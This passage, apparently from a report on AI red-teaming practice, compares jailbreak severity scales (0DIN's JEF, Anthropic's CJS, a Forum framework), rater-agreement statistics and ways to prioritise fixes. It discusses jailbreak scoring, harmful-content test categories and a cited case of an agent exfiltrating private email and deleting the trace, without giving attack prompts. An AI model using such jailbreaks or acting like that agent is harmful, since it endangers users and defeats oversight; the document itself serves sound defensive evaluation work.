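Because capability gain has so much influence, raters need to agree on what to compare the model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that shared industry practices might help. Seventeen months later, two companies could still apply the framework correctly and disagree about a score because one had tested a newer open-weight model for comparison.

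### 0DIN's JEF score

0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* argues that jailbreaks need the kind of common language that CVSS gave software flaws. The formula is in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, and gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

Every term ranges from 0 to 1. The first two are the shares of tested vendors and models that the technique breaks, capped at five vendors and 31 models. Retargetability is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works, or 0 if it can't be adapted to a different subject. Fidelity is the average quality of the outputs.

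In 0DIN's example, a technique breaks three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%:

10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

The score depends on which models the testers try. If they tested 21 more models from the same five vendors and the technique failed on all of them, the score would fall to 6.24, although the technique would be just as dangerous on the first seven.

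0DIN lists five standard tests for scoring outputs. Four check for technical content about methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent or anthrax. The fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book the model reproduces word for word. A reply must score at least 80% on the Harry Potter test or 70% on one of the others to qualify for a bounty. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists seven active scoring modules, which also cover genetic manipulation.

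The tests for drugs and weapons mostly check whether particular content is present, so a reply that mentions the right things in an order that would never work could still score highly. Other rubrics that count technical points have the same weakness.

JEF's score does not account for uplift, meaning the new capability an answer gives the user. A model that recites the first Harry Potter book provides no uplift, because anyone can borrow the book from a library, though the publisher may have good reason to object. 0DIN does require a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too willing to break content rules. This prevents researchers from earning bounties by breaking only models that barely resist. But an answer that Grok would give without a jailbreak still counts in full once another model gives it too.

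0DIN also compares models by counting the jailbreaks that work on them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because testing ended early, when Anthropic suspended access. The drop is decent evidence that the safeguards became harder to bypass with techniques 0DIN already knew, but the counts don't measure what an attacker could do with the 11 that worked on Fable 5.

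### One jailbreak, three ratings

Suppose a technique works on every vendor, model and subject that 0DIN tests, with a fidelity of 0.8. It also works on cyber requests, but the answers contain nothing that an open-weight model wouldn't already provide. Its JEF score is:

10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 9.4

Its capability gain on Anthropic's scale is 0, so the scoring stops at CJS-0. The Forum's capability-gain score is 0 as well.

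Suppose a second technique works on only one model and can't be adapted to other subjects, but finds a critical flaw that no other tool can find. For the JEF score, assume that a suitable cyber test exists and that fidelity is again 0.8.

| Jailbreak | JEF | CJS | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works everywhere, adds nothing | 9.4 | CJS-0 | Capability gain of 0 |
| Works on one model, finds a critical flaw | 2.9 | Capability gain of 4, with good reason to raise the final level | Capability gain probably 3 |

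The scales rank the two jailbreaks in opposite orders, but none of the rankings is wrong. JEF measures how broadly a technique applies, which helps 0DIN compare submissions and helps developers choose attacks for their regular tests. A score of 9.4 also suggests that several companies' safeguards share a weakness.

CJS is more useful for deciding whether a finding needs an urgent response. Anthropic wants it to help developers choose which findings to handle first and to give governments a consistent way to discuss the risk. The Forum has a similar purpose, but wants a rating that teams at different companies can share when they work on fixes. Neither rating is much use for deciding what to pay a researcher, because someone who found a brilliant bypass of a weak model would get nothing.

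A CJS-0 rating describes what attackers gain from the model today, but it can easily be misread as a judgment of the technique itself. If the developer releases a much stronger model next month with the same safeguards, the same technique could go from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A developer that had dismissed the finding as informational would then have released the stronger model despite knowing about a universal jailbreak.

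As with Log4Shell, the reviewer should try the technique on harder requests before accepting a gain of zero. Even if the gain is zero on those too, the technique should still go into the tests for the next model.

### Adding scores that measure different things

All three scales add together factors that have no common unit, so it isn't obvious how many extra targets should count as much as a technique becoming public.

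The best defence of adding the axis scores in CJS is that Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. A jailbreak's risk is roughly the harm per attack multiplied by the number of attacks, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Adding the points is therefore reasonable if each point on every axis multiplies the risk by about the same amount. The stop at zero gain also makes sense, because multiplying by zero gives zero.

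That condition is hard to meet. If each point triples the risk, the public prompt that helps a little, with a total of 7, would be 3³, or 27, times as dangerous as the secret method that finds a critical flaw, with a total of 4. It might be, if thousands of people use the prompt and nobody rediscovers the method. But Anthropic has published no evidence that a point of discoverability and a point of capability gain multiply the risk equally, and by allowing a level to be raised, it seems to admit that they sometimes don't.

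This defence doesn't work for JEF, because its terms are plain shares. A jailbreak that got every model to reply only "Sure!" would have a fidelity of 0, but the other three terms could still bring its score to 7.0. 0DIN's pass marks should prevent this by not counting such replies as successes. Multiplying the final score by fidelity would also prevent it, without a separate rule.

### When secrecy lowers the severity

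CJS includes discoverability, so its rating depends partly on who knows about the jailbreak. With the ranges assumed above, publishing the secret method would add two points to its total, even though the method and its potential damage would be the same. Red Hat avoids this by keeping a severity rating fixed when someone publishes an exploit.

It is reasonable to want discoverability somewhere in the rating, because a developer has less time to react to a prompt that thousands of people have already copied. A government official may also want one number that reflects this.

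Anthropic gives the lowest score, 0, to a technique that takes months of specialist work, and also allows it for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A tester who finds a jailbreak by chance in an afternoon could therefore bring its score down to 0 by telling only Anthropic, even though keeping it secret doesn't make it harder for someone else to find.

The time and money it takes to find a jailbreak are a better measure, because they don't depend on whether the finder keeps quiet. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* gives costs for universal jailbreaks, but these come from combinations of known techniques, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a completely new method. A team could at least record the hours and money each finding took.

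The Forum's two groups make the problem easier to manage, because a team can report a severity subtotal and a likelihood subtotal alongside the final rating. A change in publicity then affects the likelihood subtotal but not the severity subtotal. Teams that use CJS could also report two subtotals, one for the first two axes and one for the last two.

### Other harms and other products

CJS and the Forum's scale cover only cybersecurity, so they wouldn't rate any of the library's three findings or a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon. JEF covers chemical and biological threats but has no standard test for privacy or self-harm, so it couldn't rate the loan disclosure or the teenager's fasting plan.

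Extending CJS to biology would require more than new examples, because uplift is much slower to measure there than in cybersecurity. Breadth would also need a new definition. A cyber technique that works on many vulnerabilities gives an attacker many targets, whereas a biological attacker may need help with every step of a single project. Anthropic already recognises that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack, so this part of the idea could carry over.

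Capability gain is the wrong measure for harms such as the fasting plan. The teenager could find dangerous diets online, so the capability gain is close to zero, but the chatbot may still have persuaded someone to follow one. A team that applied CJS outside cybersecurity would rate this finding as informational.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic's four criteria also leave out what the jailbroken model can reach, a gap that affects cyber findings too. The same technique is a much bigger problem for a company whose agent controls its production servers than for one with a customer service chatbot. The developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never did it for CVSS.

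*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action that an agent actually took, from L0, where it did only what the user wanted or refused the attack, to L6, where several steps made the damage worse. An agent that emails private content to an outsider and then deletes the sent message reaches L6. The scale revealed that one defence with an attack success rate of zero still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope. It can't replace a jailbreak scale, though, because it measures damage in one test environment and not what the same technique would allow elsewhere.

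### Whether raters would agree

A shared scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same rating. Neither Anthropic's draft nor 0DIN's description of JEF reports a test of this, and no such test of the Forum's framework appears to be public. Consistent ratings are probably easiest to achieve with JEF, because two testers who try the same prompts on the same models can mostly count successes. They could still get different answers from the models, but they wouldn't have to judge what an attacker already knows.

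Agreement matters most at the bottom of the capability-gain axis. Suppose two reviewers rate a public, broad and easy jailbreak, and disagree only about whether it gives attackers a little help or none. With the ranges assumed above, the first reviewer's total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. The second rates capability gain 0 and stops there, so the total is 0. A one-point disagreement has changed the total by seven points, and it is about the axis that depends on an unsettled baseline.

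Studies of similar scales are somewhat encouraging. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests attacks on agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* compared severity levels computed directly from the agents' actions with the judgments of several leading language models. The models ranked the cases by severity in nearly the right order, but they all tended to miss attacks that became worse over several steps. Measuring only whether the models agreed with each other could have missed this error. Human reviewers who learned from the same rubric might also miss the same kinds of cases.

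A scale should also predict something about the real world. *CyberDualEval* (2026) introduces a four-level score for how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting a minimally sufficient answer, and reports that the score correlates with weaponization. The score can separate two demonstrations of equally severe vulnerabilities when one is much closer to a working attack. CJS has no dedicated axis for this remaining work. Its ease of weaponization axis concerns skill at using language models, so the remaining work would have to come under capability gain. The correlation supports the order of the levels, but it doesn't show that different raters would assign the same level or that the steps between levels are equal.

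A first test of CJS or the Forum's framework would take little effort. Several companies could rate the same 30 jailbreaks twice without seeing each other's scores, first with each company choosing its own baseline and then with all of them using the same fixed list of tools and models. If the ratings were much closer the second time, the baseline would be the main thing to standardise. If not, the rubrics would need rewording.

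The raters should include people who don't work for the developer. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale controlled by the companies it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP control it. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the concern is fair. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but not against a developer that initially scores the capability gain as zero.

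## When raters disagree

If one reviewer rates the library's loan disclosure 5 out of 5 for severity and another rates it 2, the right response depends on why they disagree. Averaging the scores to 3.5 would be quick, but it wouldn't account for the reason.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement: raters misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the rules leave room for interpretation, or raters hold different values. Red-team raters also disagree when some lack the knowledge to judge a reply, or when they imagine different people asking for it.

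| Why the ratings differ | Example at the library | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The second reviewer skimmed the reply and missed the name | Quality checks and a second reading |
| An unclear rubric | The rubric covers "sensitive information" but doesn't say whether a book title counts | A clearer rule |
| Missing expertise | The second reviewer doesn't know that a surname is enough to identify someone in this village | A rater who knows the subject |
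| Different values | The first reviewer thinks reading habits deserve as much secrecy as medical records | A decision by whoever is responsible for the policy |
| Different assumptions about who is asking | The first reviewer pictures an abusive former partner, the second a nosy neighbour | A rubric that states who is asking |

A team can waste a lot of effort on the wrong remedy, for example by clarifying a rule when a generalist rater doesn't know enough chemistry to apply it, or by training raters who disagree about how private a library borrower's reading should be.

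It can be hard to tell why raters disagree. Asking them for their reasons takes time, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They instead infer each rater's rules from the labels. Software tags every text with concepts from a list of 483, such as ammunition, and a simple model learns which concepts lead a given rater to answer "unsafe". Comparing the models for two raters can reveal where their rules differ. A small team could start more simply, by giving each rater a few transcripts twice. A rater who contradicts their own earlier ratings is probably careless or guessing, while one who repeats them has some other reason to disagree with a colleague.

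### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 outputs. Each calls ten of them harmful, but they agree on only five of those.

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters give the same answer on 90 of the 100 outputs, so their raw agreement is 90%. But someone who marked every output harmless without reading any of them would agree with the first rater just as often.

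Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If each rater flagged 10% of outputs at random, both would flag 1% of them and both would pass 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

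Raw agreement is misleading for rare harms because the easy harmless outputs dominate it. Suppose two raters review 100 outputs, each flags 10 as harmful, and they overlap on 5. They agree on 90% of all outputs, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. A rater who marked every output harmless without reading any would also agree with either of them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.44 for the two raters and 0 for the one who reads nothing. If harm were more common, so that each rater flagged 50 outputs and they overlapped on 45, the same raw agreement of 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

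Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, but starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For the same two raters, alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45. This differs slightly from kappa because alpha estimates chance from everyone's pooled ratings, while kappa uses how often each rater gives each rating. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By a common convention, ratings with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

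When nearly every item belongs in one class, a low kappa may be weak evidence that the raters are unreliable. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that two people agreed 85.2% of the time on whether replies were coherent, but kappa was only 0.24 because almost all the replies were coherent. A team should therefore publish the full table of counts alongside kappa.

"Consensus" can also be an easy standard to meet. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three biomedical experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, yet alpha was 0.34. When a question has only two possible answers, at least two of any three people must agree.

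### Crowds and communities

For years, red teams have had trouble agreeing on results. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had 324 crowd workers attack language models and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then re-rated each of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

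The rise from 0.32 to 0.49 suggests that some of the disagreement was only about degree. Much of the rest may have come from the vague question, since reviewers judged how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether the crowd workers knew enough about weapons and chemistry to judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine.

Some disagreement also remains after careless raters are removed. For the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed often. About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

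Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the highest share who picked the most popular answer. The second measure doesn't correct for chance, so a group that calls most conversations safe can score well on it.

*STAR*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind, tests whether belonging to the group under attack affects how a rater judges a conversation. Their red teamers held 8,360 conversations, trying in each to make a model break one rule. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken". Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the conversations in their own fields. When an attack targeted a demographic group, the annotators usually belonged to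 that group, but some of these conversations went to people outside it for comparison.

Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined rate is 45% for members, but for outsiders it is 30% in the paper's text and 39% in its table, and neither fits the 41% reported under each rule. Members and outsiders mostly rated different conversations, so part of the gap could come from the conversations themselves.

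In their explanations, group members more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass a reply. Outsiders seem to miss problems at least partly because they know less about the group, which matching raters to the group can fix.

Raters still disagreed a lot after matching (overall alpha of 0.50). Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. For instance, raters differed on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes breaks the rule. The team could settle that by adding a sentence to the rubric.

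### When specialists disagree

Hiring specialists provides missing expertise, but how much they agree depends on what they are rating. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts rate models' behaviour on chemical and biological requests. The experts' intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items, was 0.91 for how well the models resisted attack and 0.85 for how usable the harmful replies were.

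A model grader put the harmful replies in a broadly similar order to the experts but scored them 18.4 points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale. A team that escalated everything the grader scored above 70 would typically escalate replies that the experts scored in the low 50s. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

Psychiatrists agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three of them rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They shared a rubric with eight five-point scales and practised using it in a 90-minute session. Even so, the ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

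The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear (alpha = −0.20). One gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional earned a high grade. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

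The ICC is low partly because a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 can't agree with anyone about which replies are better. But the interviews make carelessness an unlikely explanation. The team could easily get the scores to match by writing one psychiatrist's standard into the rubric, but whoever wrote the rubric would have to settle the disagreement about values by choosing whose standard to use. Oesterling and colleagues likewise note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a choice about values.

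The strict psychiatrist also worried that nobody knows how isolated a user is or whom they might consult. A reply that is fine for someone with a supportive family could be dangerous for someone alone. Raters could score each reply twice, once for a typical user and once for a vulnerable one.

The psychiatrists tended to disagree more where a mistake would do more harm. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from their mean for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, about the same for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD.

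The psychiatrists probably agreed less than the chemical and biological experts because they had to judge what good care looks like. The other experts judged whether a procedure was usable, which is closer to a factual question. The comparison is rough because each study had only three experts and ICC also rises when a sample mixes very mild replies with very severe ones.

### Panels of models and panels of people

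Models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, pairs of people labelled 90 replies and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 and with the model grader at 0.71. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on 80 safety samples, the model judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. These results support using models for routine labelling, but a model that agrees with ordinary raters may also miss what they miss.

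Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If models make mistakes on the same items, the panel contains fewer independent opinions than it has members:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

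On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel of nine had about 2.2 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Even an infinitely large panel with the same correlation would have only about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). The corresponding figures for human raters were between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The best single model matched or beat the panel, but a team can't know which model is best until people have labelled some of the data.

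The tasks were unrelated to safety, so the exact figures may not apply to jailbreaks. But by Kohli's figures, a panel of five models, the size Franco used to confirm successful attacks, also provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) suggests that models can agree with each other and still differ from specialists. Four models judging conversations about suicide risk reached an inter-rater reliability of 0.78. But when the researchers compared one of them, GPT-4o, with clinicians, the most common disagreement was over replies that the clinicians considered best practice and the model rated as potentially very harmful. Repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.92 or higher, so using one model to rate a conversation five times adds little to rating it once.

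Disagreement between models can help a team decide which findings people should read. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that people disagreed more often on answers that had also divided the model judges. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so their agreement didn't prove that an answer was right. Disagreement can also vary with the type of harm. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of safety classifiers had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks than the others but more about chemical weapons, so it would be a poor choice as the only screen for cyber findings.

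### Four generalists and a chemist

Suppose a tester asks the library's chatbot how to clean a mouldy book, and it recommends mixing two household cleaners. Four generalists rate the reply 1 out of 5. A chemist rates it 5, because the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. The team escalates anything that scores at least 4.

| Rule | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | The team closes the finding |
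| Mean | 1.8 | The team closes the finding |
| Highest rating | 5 | The team escalates it |
| Two raters, plus an arbitrator if they are far apart | Depends on who rates first | An arbitrator sees it only if the chemist is one of the first two raters |
| Whole distribution | Four 1s and a 5 | Nothing, until someone decides how to treat such a split |

The majority rating and the mean both obscure the only informed opinion. The mean also hides that anything unusual happened, because four 2s and a 1 would give the same 1.8.

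In the DICES dataset, the safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. On about 105 of them (30% of the total), the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, so a majority vote would have passed them. The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect company policy rather than dangers that the crowd missed.

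Using the highest rating protects against missed dangers but creates many false alarms. If each of five raters wrongly gives a high score to 5% of harmless outputs, and their mistakes are independent, the highest-rating rule would escalate about 226 of every 1,000 harmless outputs, while a majority rule would escalate about one.

Arbitration can do better than either because the arbitrator can side with a minority rater who has the better argument. In STAR, if two ratings are at least two steps apart, a third person reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives a separate rating with reasons. At the library, the arbitrator could look up whether the two cleaning products react and side with the chemist. But if the first two raters are both generalists, they will agree on a 1 and nobody will call an arbitrator. Two raters picked at random from the five will include the chemist only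 40% of the time. STAR reduces this problem by matching raters and arbitrators to the subject before anyone rates.

The arbitrator should know the subject, and may not be the most senior person available. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of model safety in South Asian languages, had a senior reviewer settle the final labels. That is reasonable for borderline wording, but a senior editor would be no better than the four generalists at judging the cleaners.

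Researchers sometimes drop contested items instead. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* excluded 34 of 300 items because its two raters disagreed on them and there was no third rater to break the tie. This is honest, but it makes the human labels an easier test for a grader because the hardest items are gone. In triage, the same rule would discard contested findings such as the poisonous gas case.

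For dangerous subjects, a sensible rule is to let the highest rating from a qualified person set a provisional severity, which a second specialist then checks. A chemist could escalate a finding about cleaning advice without anyone else's agreement, but would have no special say over a rude poem. If no second chemist is available that day, the provisional rating should stand until one is.

### Keeping the disagreement and still deciding

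Many researchers object to reducing ratings to one label. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to preserve the full range of views, because safety depends partly on people's social and cultural background. Oesterling and colleagues warn that majority votes can silence minorities and leave ambiguous rules unfixed. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the psychiatrists' scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

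Even when raters disagree, a developer has to choose whether to fix the flaw, restrict the product or ship it unchanged, and a histogram of ratings isn't enough to make that choice. Weidinger and colleagues describe disagreement as useful information, but say that red teaming needs clear safety recommendations. Their arbitrator therefore adds a third rating, and all three are kept on record.

The spread of ratings can change what the team does even when the average stays the same. A finding that everyone rates 3 can go into the ordinary queue. If half the raters give a finding a 1 and half give it a 5, the team should first find out why. If some raters lack knowledge, one expert may settle the matter. If the raters hold different values, adding 100 more would only give a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided. In that case, someone responsible for the product has to choose, and should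 record the reason and the strongest dissent.

The dissent may also suggest a better fix. In the psychiatrists' case, the chatbot could say that it is an AI and not a professional, which would meet the strict psychiatrist's standard without violating the more lenient one's. The third psychiatrist warned that people close the chat when a safe reply feels cold or generic, and might object to a reminder in every message. The team could test whether a single reminder at the start is enough.

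## Choosing what to fix first

The library now has severity ratings for its three findings but only one programmer to fix them. Starting with the most severe finding seems obvious, but it can be the wrong choice if that finding will probably never hurt anyone and a milder one hurts people every day. Expected harm puts the two on the same scale:

expected harm = likelihood × consequence

Suppose finding A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a harm of size 1,000,000, while finding B causes 2,000 harms of size 1 every year. A's expected harm is 1,000 a year and B's is 2,000, so B comes first, even though A's worst outcome is a million times as bad as any one of B's. The two findings tie if A's chance is 1 in 500, and if it is 1 in 400, A's expected harm rises to 2,500 a year and A comes first.

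### When the likelihood is a guess

Nobody can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-400 chance by reading a transcript, so the team will usually have a range. Suppose it thinks 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 are equally plausible for finding A. Expected harm depends on the average of the two probabilities, which is 0.26%, or about 1 in 385. That makes A's expected harm 2,600 and puts it ahead of B. The high figure dominates the average, which is why the average is well above the natural middle guess of 1 in 1,000 (five times the low figure and a fifth of the high one). A team that is very unsure about a small probability should therefore usually treat the finding as more dangerous than its middle guess suggests.

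The team only needs to know whether A's chance is above or below 1 in 500, not the precise figure. The sizes of the harms are also uncertain. Someone who thinks A's harm is three times as large will put A first even with the same likelihood.

### A separate rule for catastrophes

Expected harm is a good guide when a team faces many similar risks, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. It may be a poor guide when a single event could kill thousands of people, because later good luck can't offset that. The team can also use weekly complaints to correct its estimate of B, but it may not discover that it underestimated A until the disaster happens.

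A finding like A can also go unfixed forever if findings like B keep arriving. Each finding like A has about a 1% chance of causing a disaster within ten years. If 20 of them are left unfixed, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 2% every year.

The objection to giving catastrophes automatic priority is that an imaginative writer can present almost any finding as one. The team could then spend all its time on remote possibilities while B hurts 2,000 people a year.

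A reasonable compromise is a second queue, with its own staff and deadlines, for findings whose potential harm exceeds a set threshold. A finding would need some evidence to enter this queue, such as a specialist's confirmation that the output gives an attacker real help. The team could then rank findings within the queue by expected harm. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, because it can't be derived from the expected-harm formula.

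### What software security learned

Software teams have long used CVSS scores to decide what to repair, but CVSS measures severity, not the chance of an attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that chance. Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines the score as a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of choosing from about 239,000 published vulnerabilities, using the exploitation recorded over the following 30 days.

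| Rule | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of exploited vulnerabilities covered | Share of fixes that covered an exploited vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix those with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | About the same | 47% |

The first rule requires about 121,000 fixes and the second about 14,000. Empirical Security develops EPSS and did the comparison itself, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the difference is very large.

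The first version of EPSS used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. The third used about 1,500, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that it was 82% better than earlier versions at distinguishing exploited vulnerabilities. The fifth version came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633, up from 0.514, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect prediction scores 1.

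An EPSS score needs some care in an expected-harm calculation because it covers only 30 days. A 1% chance every 30 days adds up to about 12% over a year. The score also doesn't measure how an attack would affect a particular organisation.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. A listing shows that exploitation is realistic, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it isn't. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells a rival catalogue, claims in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA lists a vulnerability.

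A third approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a decision tree. CERT/CC developed it as an alternative to CVSS and released the first version in 2019. A team using it answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action, so the team doesn't have to assign points to factors such as public exposure.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their repair deadlines using four questions:

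- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the vulnerability in the catalogue of exploited ones?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- Does it give the attacker partial or total control?

The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes the strictest case. If the system is exposed, the vulnerability is in the catalogue, and an automated attack gives total control, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines, which the firm calls "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The firm also notes that the guidance doesn't address vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before CISA lists them or that have no patch.

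Using a decision tree still requires data about each vulnerability. Garrity reports that CISA has provided SSVC assessments for only 45.8% of published vulnerabilities, so agencies have to assess the rest themselves or get assessments elsewhere.

### Which inputs exist for AI flaws

A team that wanted to copy these methods for AI findings would have some of the inputs already.

| Question | Source for software | Source for AI flaws |
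|---|---|---|
| Can attackers reach the flaw? | Lists of exposed systems | The developer's records of who has access and which tools the model can use |
| Are attackers already using it? | CISA's catalogue | The developer's own logs, but apparently no shared public catalogue |
| Can attackers automate it? | SSVC assessments | A test in which the attack runs unattended |
| What would they gain? | SSVC's partial or total control | Uplift tests and the permissions of the affected product |
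| How likely is an attack in the next 30 days? | EPSS | Apparently no equivalent |

The last input will be the hardest to create. EPSS collects evidence on about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month, and each has a public identifier that connects the evidence to the flaw. Attackers can reword a jailbreak indefinitely, and most of the evidence of its use is in AI companies' private logs. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer has no logs.

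For now, a decision tree is probably the better method to borrow, because a team can answer most of its questions without years of attack data. In the case of the library's loan disclosure, anyone can reach the chatbot, a script could repeat the attack, and the attack reveals private data. The librarians don't know whether anyone has used the attack, but they can search the chat logs.

### How often a behaviour occurs in real use

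Developers' misuse reports are the easiest place to start. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, for example, describes real cases of fraud, hacking and surveillance. If a finding would enable the misuse in one of these cases, the case is good evidence that someone wants to do it, so the finding should be fixed sooner. The reports are much weaker evidence of how often misuse happens, because they cover only what the developer detected and chose to publish.

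Software such as Clio, which groups conversations without staff having to read them, can help estimate how often people try an attack. Suppose it shows that 20 of the library chatbot's 2,000 weekly conversations resemble the attack that revealed a borrower's name. If the attack works one time in ten, about two names leak each week. The estimate depends on how well the groups match the attack, and it leaves out misuse too rare to form a group.

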